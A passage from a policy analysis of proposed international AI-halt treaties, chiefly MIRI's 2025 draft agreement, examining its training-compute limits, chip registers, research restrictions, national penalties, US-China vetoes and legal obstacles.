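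Finke recommends that states keep the limits for a fixed period and set up a new organization at the start to specify the conditions for further development when the period ended. States would thus join before knowing what test their companies would face. To make this acceptable, he would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

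## The MIRI agreement (2025): limits, declarations and approval of training runs

MIRI thinks nobody can yet judge whether a frontier system is safe enough to continue. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Their agreement therefore bans training above a fixed limit and lets officials decide only about smaller runs.

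MIRI published two versions of its agreement about two months apart. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The treaty's drafters acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. In November, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published a fuller version, which added a plan for finding the world's AI chips and a sequence of stages that could lead to a ban. Their 2026 conference version includes the argument but not the treaty articles.

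The two texts set the same training limits and share much of their wording. They differ mainly in who makes decisions and what happens when nobody decides.

### Who runs the agreement

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. All Parties would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to adopt the budget and elect members of a fifteen-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten would rotate among regions. The council would make most decisions by simple majority, so no single country could block them.

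The November agreement replaces the agency with a "coalition". Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. A staff organization, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), receives declarations and maintains the technical rules, but either council member can veto its decisions. Other states can join the council only if both members agree, though they may be invited to some of its discussions. The council must call a conference of all Parties every three years.

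The council can also amend the agreement, and amendments take effect once the council's members agree. By joining, a country such as France or India would therefore accept in advance any change that the United States and China made later.

The notes to the book's treaty had described starting with only the United States and China as an alternative in which each would give up less autonomy. Scher and colleagues adopt this approach because most frontier development happens in those two countries and because a small council can change the rules quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect American and Chinese influence, access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions to bring nearly all other countries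 into the agreement.

The change makes it easier to imagine the United States and China joining, because under the book's treaty eight states with no large AI industry could have outvoted both of them on a training limit. But it can also cause deadlock. If the CTB's Director-General learned that better algorithms had made 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous, they could immediately cut the limit to 3 × 10²³, but the cut would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Under the book's treaty, a majority of the council could have kept the cut in place.

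The November text also replaces many uses of "shall" with the present tense, as in "Each Party ensures". Many legal systems write duties this way, so the change need not weaken them. But negotiators would probably restore "shall", if only to prevent disputes over whether a sentence states a duty or an expectation.

### What Article IV bans

Article IV(1) bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold as Miotti and Wasil's moratorium two years earlier. Unlike their treaty, MIRI's agreement bans only training, so people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before a dangerous system exists, because controlling how people run a finished model would require much more invasive measures.

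Under the agreement, training runs include pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of data), later fine-tuning for particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of a model after its pre-training. All further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Without this limit, a developer could take one of the many large models available for download and use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it. The limit would have prohibited the way DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1, which was to train an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason through problems. The compute estimates for the two models are rounded, but the difference between them suggests that this extra training took well over 10²³ FLOP.

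The limits apply to each run, and neither Article II nor Article IV explains when several runs count as one. A developer could improve an old model in a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each too small to need a declaration, and use 9 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The CTB would surely treat this as evasion, but the text would be stronger if the limits applied to all training on the same model over a set period. The definition of training also leaves out computation used to generate training data with another model, since that adjusts no parameters.

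Article II defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it assumes that anyone who breaks the Article IV limits without the CTB's authorization is trying to build one. This would apply even to a company that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an unauthorized weather model, and the article gives the company no way to prove otherwise. The rule saves governments from arguing at length about a developer's intent, but it treats a careless company like a dangerous one.

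Scher and colleagues point to arms control for examples of numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. States have also agreed to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### The ban threshold and current models

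Scher and colleagues describe 10²⁴ FLOP as slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. That description fits the leading open models, including gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for download that month and Scher and colleagues estimate used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the largest models used far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training and supplied much of the paper's data, has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

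The newest frontier models are harder to compare with the agreement's thresholds because their developers generally do not publish training computation. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the training computation of frontier models was growing by four to five times a year. If that growth continued, the largest models of mid-2026 would have used more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over 2,000 times the ban threshold. This is only an extrapolation, and companies may have put more of their computation into running models than into training them.

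The last column of the table shows when a developer could match each model using 10²⁴ FLOP, if better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year.

| Model | Release | Estimated training computation | Multiple of the ban threshold | Could be matched within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 | End of 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 | Spring 2026 |
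| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 | Early 2027 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 | Early 2031 |

The dates are rough, since the trend is an average and progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. They chose a low limit partly to leave room for such progress, which the agreement would slow by restricting research on better algorithms. Nobody has restricted that research, so the limit has become looser since they proposed it.

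### Declaring a run and getting it approved

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP require permission. Before a run starts, the Party must give the CTB the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. CTB staff examine the data under supervision, with a record of who has seen what, and can refuse the run if the Party does not give them enough access. The CTB also approves in advance small changes the developer may make during the run, because engineers often have to adjust a run that is going badly.

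American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors must check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the CTB maintains. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

The book's treaty was much more lenient. Under its *Article IV*, a run could go ahead if the ISIA had not responded within thirty days. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked, though a Party could appeal against excessive delay. The notes describe this as "reporting but not approval", although the agency could refuse a run if it did not get proper access to the data.

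A slow or overworked agency, or political disagreement, would therefore have let training continue under the first text but would stop it under the second. For example, if the United States and China could not agree on the first whitelist, nobody in any member country could legally train a model above 10²² FLOP.

If the CTB asks, developers must hand over the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The CTB can test the models and use the results to revise the limits. If its monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause one run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. The agreement does not define "worrisome" or limit how long a pause can last.

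But the veto weakens the pause power. Suppose tests halfway through an American company's approved run show that the model has become very good at breaking into networks. The CTB orders a pause, but the United States can veto the order, because each council member can veto the CTB's decisions. The Chinese inspector who approved the run has no clear right to withdraw that approval. The agreement could fix this with one sentence providing that a pause remains in force until both council members agree to lift it.

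The CTB can also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the CTB will approve smaller runs of the same kind. In the November text, an exception takes effect unless the United States or China vetoes it, whereas the book's treaty required a two-thirds vote of the council.

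The exceptions are sensible, since a model that recognizes tumors is unlikely to take over the world. But developers would have an incentive to present general systems as medical ones. The agreement does not specify how the Director-General should tell them apart, and a general language model trained on medical papers would be hard to classify.

### A foreign veto over domestic projects

A start-up in the United States or China that wanted to train a modest language model would need approval from an official of the other country. The rule would apply to models far below the frontier. At $3 an hour for each H100, renting enough chips for 10²² FLOP would cost about $8,400, and reaching the ban threshold would cost about $840,000. Both *Thomson* models, EngGPT2 and GPT-3, which is now six years old, would have needed approval from both countries.

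The strategic objection is that a rival could use its veto for commercial advantage or as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The inspectors must check the whitelist, but the agreement does not limit their grounds for refusal. A Party can complain to the Executive Council, but the country that refused has a veto there.

The CTB must pass everything it receives about declared runs to the United States and China, and Article X forbids it to filter or withhold information from them. But Article XIII bars Parties from access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The two articles conflict if a saved copy of a model counts as information. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement.

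The MIRI paper does not defend the veto separately, but it justifies intrusive verification in general by pointing to mutual distrust. Each government would suspect the other of hiding chips and would not believe its declarations. If one side thinks the other is cheating, it has a reason to cheat too, and the agreement falls apart. The paper therefore calls for each country to be able to check compliance itself.

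This is a strong argument for letting inspectors see the code and count the chips, but a weaker one for letting them forbid the run. The agreement could require a Chinese inspector to approve an American run after confirming that it was within the limit and used only approved methods. IAEA inspectors have a similar role at nuclear plants, since a state does not need their permission to start a reactor. The precedents that Scher and colleagues give for permanent inspectors in private businesses, such as the officials in American slaughterhouses and nuclear plants, involve a government's inspectors working in their own country.

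A defender of the veto could answer that rules always need interpreting, and the two countries may not trust any third party to do it. The veto is also mutual, so if China blocked American medical models without good reason, the United States could block Chinese ones, and both would have an interest in restraint. From MIRI's point of view, even a complete breakdown of approvals would be tolerable, because there would be less training.

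Mutual restraint between the United States and China does not protect other countries. A French company would also need American and Chinese approval, and France could not retaliate against a refusal because it would have no veto. An agreement that seeks nearly universal membership would do better to require inspectors to give reasons linked to its terms, and to let a panel that includes other Parties overrule a refusal within a few weeks. The United States and China might reject these changes, but they would give up less if the changes applied only to runs in third countries, where neither has a national project to protect.

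The agreement does not exempt military projects. Article VII lets automated monitoring replace some physical access at sensitive sites, but Article IV still requires foreign inspectors at the site of any training run above 10²² FLOP. Militaries are unlikely to accept inspectors at sensitive sites, so they would have to train their larger models at sites they were willing to open to a rival.

### Declaring the chips

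Article V requires Parties to put every "covered chip cluster" in a facility they have declared to the CTB, because a developer would need hidden chips to avoid the inspectors. A cluster is covered if its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of sixteen H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, have fast connections between them or work together on a task. The memory test, which the book's treaty did not have, makes it harder to spread a training run across many small groups of chips.

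The hardware rule's figure of sixteen H100s determines how long a training run would take to reach the training limits. At about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues reach these figures by assuming that the chips run at half of top speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit.

At the 40% efficiency that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes, someone with sixteen undeclared chips would need about nine days to break the reporting rule and two and a half years to break the ban. The drafters accept the risk of unreported runs because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They also want to leave hobbyists alone, and few individuals own that many chips. The book had treated eight chips as a clearly safe number, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the CTB may have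 to return to it.

The agreement's wording leaves a gap at exactly sixteen chips. A covered cluster must have more than sixteen, but the clause that lets owners keep chips outside declared facilities refers to fewer than sixteen. Manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight, so two servers would fall into this gap.

Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each Party must find all its covered clusters, move them to declared facilities where necessary, and send the CTB a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Parties must update it at least every 90 days. These requirements are far more precise than the hardware declarations in Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

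Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centers could stay where they are under monitoring, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

The CTB must receive 14 days' notice before a Party moves AI chips, even within one country, and must approve the move. The book's treaty only required that the agency have a chance to watch. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB certifies their destruction. These rules make sense for a shipment of a thousand chips, but the transfer rule applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", and the definition of AI chips includes GPUs, the processors in gaming computers. Taken literally, the rule would require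 a shop to get international approval to deliver a graphics card. The rule needs a minimum size, which would fit well in the annex that is supposed to define AI chips more precisely.

To keep the register complete, the CTB would also monitor chip factories and track each new chip from manufacture to installation in a declared facility. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitoring is practical because the supply chain is so concentrated.

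Finding the chips already in circulation is harder. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit, and when governments could expect to have registered those clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
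| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Starting with the largest clusters brings most of the world's AI chips under monitoring quickly, since most of them are in a small number of facilities. But the appendix's timetable contradicts Article V, which allows 120 days for every cluster. A Party that followed the appendix would be in breach from day 121. Under the appendix, a hidden cluster of 900 chips would also not have to be on the register until day 100, although it could finish a training run at the ban threshold in 13 days.

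Governments would search for undeclared chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and undercover operations. They might also inspect aluminum smelters, which use as much power as a large data center and could hide one. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The chips' owners would have to declare them to a body that passes all its information to the United States, whose export controls the smugglers broke. The agreement contains no amnesty, although the appendix suggests paying people to hand over chips. An amnesty would probably make the register more accurate than inspections would.

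The veto also weakens surprise inspections. Any Party can request one at a suspected site, but the Executive Council must approve it unanimously, so either of the two countries with the most AI chips could block an inspection on its own territory. The book's treaty would require only a majority. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country's intelligence services would keep watching, but neither can replace a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

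### The staged version

The book's treaty drafters advised against taking smaller steps first because they thought the situation was already out of hand. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to agree to a halt, and their Appendix C describes how the two countries might reach one gradually. They present this as one possible path, not a recommendation.

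In the first stage, the two presidents make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments begin tracking chips and make limited declarations. In the second stage, the governments set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centers, and notify each other before major training runs. Other countries can voluntarily disclose information in the same format.

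The third stage includes negotiations on the ban and tests of ways to verify what chips are doing. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, governments work on making superintelligence safe, and they build it only in the sixth, once they have solutions.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. A shared list of data centers would make a later register much easier to check, and advance notice of training runs would show whether each government can find out what its own companies are planning. The secure communications of the second stage no longer look far-fetched, since the US-China incident channel that Scott Bessent described resembles them. But nothing he mentioned would require either government to declare a data center or a training run.

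The plan sets no dates or triggering events for moving to the next stage, so governments could stay in the second for years. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes an agreement harder to verify, as chips spread and algorithms improve. If the first three stages took three years and algorithms kept improving at the rate they cite, the ban threshold would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² FLOP to block the same models. Sixteen H100s could reach that in 27 days, compared with two years for the proposed threshold, so the limit on unmonitored chips would no longer prevent banned training runs.

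## The MIRI agreement (2025): banned research and national penalties

The ban threshold would have to keep falling because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. To stop that progress, Article VIII of MIRI's agreement restricts some kinds of research, and Article IX has each Party empower an agency to enforce the restrictions and penalize people who break them.

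### Why a limit on training is not enough

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. At that rate, the requirement would fall 27-fold in three years. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce roughly what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4.

The hardware rule would weaken at the same rate. To keep today's margin, governments would have to lower the limit of sixteen unmonitored H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers within about three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to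 try.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. They estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of average progress. A government tracking steady progress can lower the limits in time, but a leap may come with little warning. Approaches to AI other than today's deep learning might also need far fewer chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not hold up if one succeeded. They think much better methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than current models need.

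The factor of three is uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about ten times a year, but its individual results run from 2 to 400, and it describes its method as quite unreliable because there was little data. In December 2025 MIRI published a post titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match what an earlier model could do. One plausible reason for a high figure is that newcomers can train on text written by stronger models. The agreement would still allow this, since existing models stay in use and its definition of training omits the computation that generates training data.

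The table applies these rates to the ban threshold for three years. The last column gives the time sixteen H100s, running at a combined 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, would need to reach the new limit.

| Yearly factor | Source of the figure | Factor over three years | Limit that would block the same models | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 8 | 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 months |
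| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 27 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 6 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 216 | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.4 days |
| 10 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 1,000 | 10²¹ FLOP | 17.5 hours |
| 60 | MIRI, catch-up progress | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 minutes |

At the lower rates, governments could keep up for a few years by revising the limits, which is much less intrusive than policing scientists. At a factor of sixty a year, the ban threshold would have to fall within about thirteen months to 10²² FLOP, where the duty to declare now begins.

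*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, argues that much of the measured progress in algorithms may be a consequence of larger training runs. Its extrapolations attribute most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, and a later correction to how developers divided their computation between model size and training text. Both changes brought larger gains as runs grew. If that is right, a cap on training would also slow progress in algorithms, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But the evidence is partly extrapolated, and a government that wrongly relied on it might not discover the mistake until someone had trained a dangerous model on a few dozen chips.

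### What Article VIII restricts

In the November agreement, Article VIII covers only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it needs;
- ways of spreading training over many places that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to get around the FLOP limits;
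- advances in the manufacture of AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The rules on chips protect verification. A data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide. Inspectors can count chips because the supply chain is concentrated, and a simpler way to make chips would end that concentration. Read literally, though, the last two items describe the ordinary business of Nvidia and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

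Restricted research is either controlled or prohibited. A laboratory may continue controlled research if its government monitors the work and makes it available to the CTB's Research Controls division. Parties may not do prohibited research and must prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing it.

The article does not assign any of the four kinds of research to either class. The division, which has a representative from each Party, decides how to classify them and can change the classification later. A chip designer who read the agreement could not tell whether her job would soon involve more paperwork or become illegal. She could ask the division, which has a duty to answer researchers' questions, and this would help cautious people a good deal. But in an urgent case the Director-General can change the classification immediately for up to thirty days. National criminal law would therefore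 have to follow a list that an international body can change. Countries also change their lists of illegal drugs, but they publish each change before they prosecute anyone under it, and Article VIII does not require the division to publish anything.

### The broader wording of September 2025

The book's treaty, in its *Article VIII*, restricted much more.

| Subject | September 2025 | November 2025 |
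|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement in the ability of frontier models or in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI | Only significant gains toward superintelligence or dramatic savings in computation |
| Distributed training | All such methods, and any designed for consumer hardware | Only those that would allow ASI outside monitored sites or evade the FLOP limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only if it would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
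| Chips | Better manufacturing and better designs | The same |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption | Permitted and encouraged if they do not advance general abilities |

The September text would have covered a student's chess program built on handwritten rules, because such a program is AI but does not use machine learning. The November notes mention rule-based AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, only as fields that the agreement might restrict later.

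The narrower wording is easier to defend, but it permits much of what Scher and colleagues want to stop. They worry about gradual progress, which consists largely of small improvements. Twenty-two improvements that each cut the computation by 5% would together cut it by a factor of three. The September text would have restricted research on all twenty-two. To do the same, the November text would need to let the division judge improvements by their combined effect.

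The exemption for applications has a different weakness. It covers only research that leaves general abilities unchanged, but nobody could have known in advance whether the transformer would do so. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate languages, so a regulator at the time would probably have treated it as a specific application and encouraged it. A regulator might test whether a method still works when another team applies it to an unrelated task. That test would have caught the transformer, though probably after the researchers had published it.

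### Funding, teaching and publishing

Article VIII(4) forbids Parties to "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research. Its examples are funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. The list is long because researchers can split a project between countries. In the paper's example, a company in one country hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and each of the three states is responsible for its part.

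The paragraph binds only the Parties themselves. If a state university taught a prohibited method, its government would probably be in breach. The case of a private university is less clear, because the government's duty to control other people covers prohibited research, and a lecture on someone else's method may not count as research. To close this gap, the MIRI text needs a rule on people and companies like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

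### A national agency and its penalties

Under Article IX(1), each Party must create or designate an agency. The agency must know the researchers who work close to the restricted areas and explain the limits to them. It must also set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, and penalize researchers and organizations that do restricted research. Each Party must pass or amend statutes where the agency needs them.

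Article IX requires only that penalties be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and sufficient to deter. Legislators in each country would have to define the forbidden act, decide whether a researcher must have known that her work was restricted, and choose between fines and prison. A Party could comply with administrative fines alone. The article sets no minimum sentence or deadline, and it does not require a Party to punish its nationals for work abroad. By contrast, the British bill spells out intention and recklessness, and the anonymous moratorium draft of 2023 requires a criminal offense.

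Proportionality and deterrence can also conflict. Suppose a secret training method would save a company $50 million, and the agency catches one violator in five. The fine would have to exceed $250 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. A legislature might consider $1 million proportionate to an offense that hurt nobody, and other Parties would have no agreed figure to cite in challenging that amount.

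The penalty clause has two errors that negotiators should correct. It requires penalties for "restricted" research, which includes the controlled research that Article VIII lets laboratories do under monitoring, so it should refer to prohibited research. It also leaves out illegal training. Article IV bars each Party from permitting runs above the limits but has no penalty clause. If a company trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP using only approved methods, its government would have failed in its duty to prevent the run, but neither article would clearly require the government to punish the company.

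Scher and colleagues expect that penalties may need to be severe. They cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for unauthorized disclosure, and note that states have sometimes punished the disclosure of secrets as treason. They suggest in a footnote that Parties may wish to explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth".

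This would take more than a wider reading of existing law. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, defines crimes against humanity as acts such as murder committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A researcher who believes her system will cure diseases is not attacking civilians. The phrase "at the expense of" could mean wanting to harm people, which would cover almost nobody, or accepting a risk to them, which might cover much of a frontier company's staff. The United States and China, where most of these researchers work, have not joined the court.

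### Keeping track of researchers

Article IX(2) suggests ways for the treaty body to check that the bans work. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, with the researcher's home state watching for misconduct. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organizations and monitor researchers' employment. The September version's *Article IX* would also have allowed monitoring of researchers' whereabouts, but the November text drops this.

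Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the group critical to frontier development is small, probably in the hundreds. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers or announcements for six leading models, and used that to estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the main chip companies, and several million or more have some technical knowledge of AI. An agency could follow 5,000 people fairly closely, but it would have to rely on tips for the larger groups.

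Governments can also discourage banned research by giving researchers other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that nobody would hire them to build weapons. AI researchers whom the agreement put out of work would need a similar program, and governments would have to compete with the pay that AI companies offer.

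Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with common hardware could work on other approaches to AI unnoticed. AI systems could also do prohibited research, leaving no researcher to interview. The drafters wrote in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. AI companies now report that their models do a growing share of their research, so that judgment should be reassessed.

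The duty to handle accidental discoveries is sensible, but Article IX does not protect the person who reports one. Suppose a doctoral student tries to fix an unstable training run and finds a method that halves the computation it needs. If reporting the method could lead to an investigation, she may prefer to say nothing and keep using it. Article IX would work much better if it promised not to penalize anyone who reports promptly.

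### The presumption about unauthorized training

Article II(2)(a) treats unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build ASI, as does Article II of the September text. This presumption does not cover restricted research, so a scientist who worked on a prohibited algorithm would not automatically count as pursuing ASI.

The rule applies "for the purposes of this Agreement", so it applies primarily to disputes between states. Article XII, as MIRI describes it, lets Parties respond to credible evidence that a state or company is trying to develop ASI. They can restrict trade, refuse visas and, as a last resort, launch targeted cyber or military operations. Under the presumption, an unauthorized training run above the limit would itself count as evidence of that aim.

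Criminal trials have different rules. Suppose a company has permission for a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but the run crashes twice and the engineers use 1.1 × 10²⁴ before they finish. If the country had copied the agreement's presumption into an offense of attempting to build ASI, the court would have to find that the engineers were trying to make a machine able to destroy humanity. An American court could not apply such a law, because the US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that the state may not avoid proving intent by telling jurors that the law presumes it. The European Court of Human Rights allows some presumptions against defendants, but only within reasonable limits that preserve the rights of the defense, so one that defendants cannot rebut would probably fail.

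A legislature can avoid the problem by creating a simpler offense of knowingly training a model above the limit without authorization. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the run exceeded the limit, that it was unauthorized, and that the defendant knew both facts. The engineers in the example would have a defense if they had honestly lost count, but could be convicted if they had watched the total pass the limit and continued. Judges could impose longer sentences on defendants who intended to build ASI.

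### Free speech and scientific freedom

A ban on research is harder to reconcile with free speech than a ban on training. Running a cluster of chips is conduct, which governments routinely regulate. Publishing a paper and teaching a class are speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very difficult for the government to stop either in advance. The list in Article VIII(4) includes both conduct and speech.

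Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argue that this case is an exception. Their main precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act made all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons Restricted Data as soon as anyone produced it, even a private scientist who had never seen a government document, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it.

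Courts have never fully tested the precedent. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, but similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. Scher and colleagues conclude that a regulator has to make everyday decisions about where the boundary lies, and they give that job to the Research Controls division. The case also suggests that a court order may not keep an idea secret for long once several people understand it. Nuclear weapons research began inside secret government projects, whereas much AI research is public, and Scher and colleagues admit that private companies already hold much of the know-how.

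The other American examples are mixed. A 1951 law lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use inventions that affect national security, and the government has issued hundreds of such orders on patents related to cryptography. Export rules also restricted cryptography until 1996. But strong encryption still spread around the world, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the successor rules on encryption code violated the First Amendment, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A separate MIRI paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (September 2025), examines the litigation risks and also covers administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment.

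Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, reasoning that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the United States, restricting funding is much safer than restricting publication, because a government that declines to pay for research does not silence anyone. But cutting funding would have little effect on the companies that do most frontier work, since they use their own money.

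Scientists have also restrained themselves, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those experiments were of a new kind, and the biologists largely agreed on the danger. AI researchers are divided about the danger of their work, and many of their employers' business plans depend on the research that Article VIII would forbid.

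The article may also obstruct the alignment research that the halt is meant to make time for. MIRI wants decades to solve the alignment problem, but this research often makes models more capable. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers began largely as alignment research and became one of the methods that made chatbots commercially useful. Article VIII exempts specific applications but not safety research. The division could classify alignment work as controlled and let it continue under monitoring, though researchers would have a stronger guarantee if this were written into the article.

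### Authoritarian misuse

An agency that monitors scientists, their jobs and their publications would be useful to a repressive government. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some authoritarian risk but argue that the alternative is worse. If companies keep racing, they say, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence and could become impossible to remove. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear publications. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control would limit abuse.

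The comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks a company could control it. It fits less well with MIRI's own view that developers are not on track to align such a system, so nobody could rule with it. It also compares the whole agreement with an unrestricted race. Governments could instead adopt the limits on chips and training without restricting individual scientists. That would remove much of the authoritarian risk, but the limits would weaken as algorithms improved.

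Multilateral control is a limited safeguard here, because only the United States and China hold the vetoes and receive the reports on researchers. Article X also weakens protection for whistleblowers, the people most likely to expose abuse. It promises to protect their identities, but its rule against withholding information from the two governments has no exception for them. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a hidden laboratory, the CTB would have to choose between hiding her name from the Chinese government and obeying that rule. The text should explicitly give priority to protecting identities.

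## Where the drafts agree and where they differ

Ten of the texts are detailed enough to compare duty by duty. Five of the outlines have no binding verb, so the last column reads "Outline" for them. The licensing figure for *A Narrow Path* comes from ControlAI's later briefs to lawmakers.

| Draft | Ban threshold | Oversight threshold | Who permits | What is declared, and to whom | What states must punish | Binding verb |
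|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous moratorium draft | 500 million parameters | None | Nobody | Reports on request, to an oversight body | Developing AGI or ASI, and aiding it | Firm duty |
| TAISC | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody; only the joint laboratory may train | No schedule known | No offense known | Outline |
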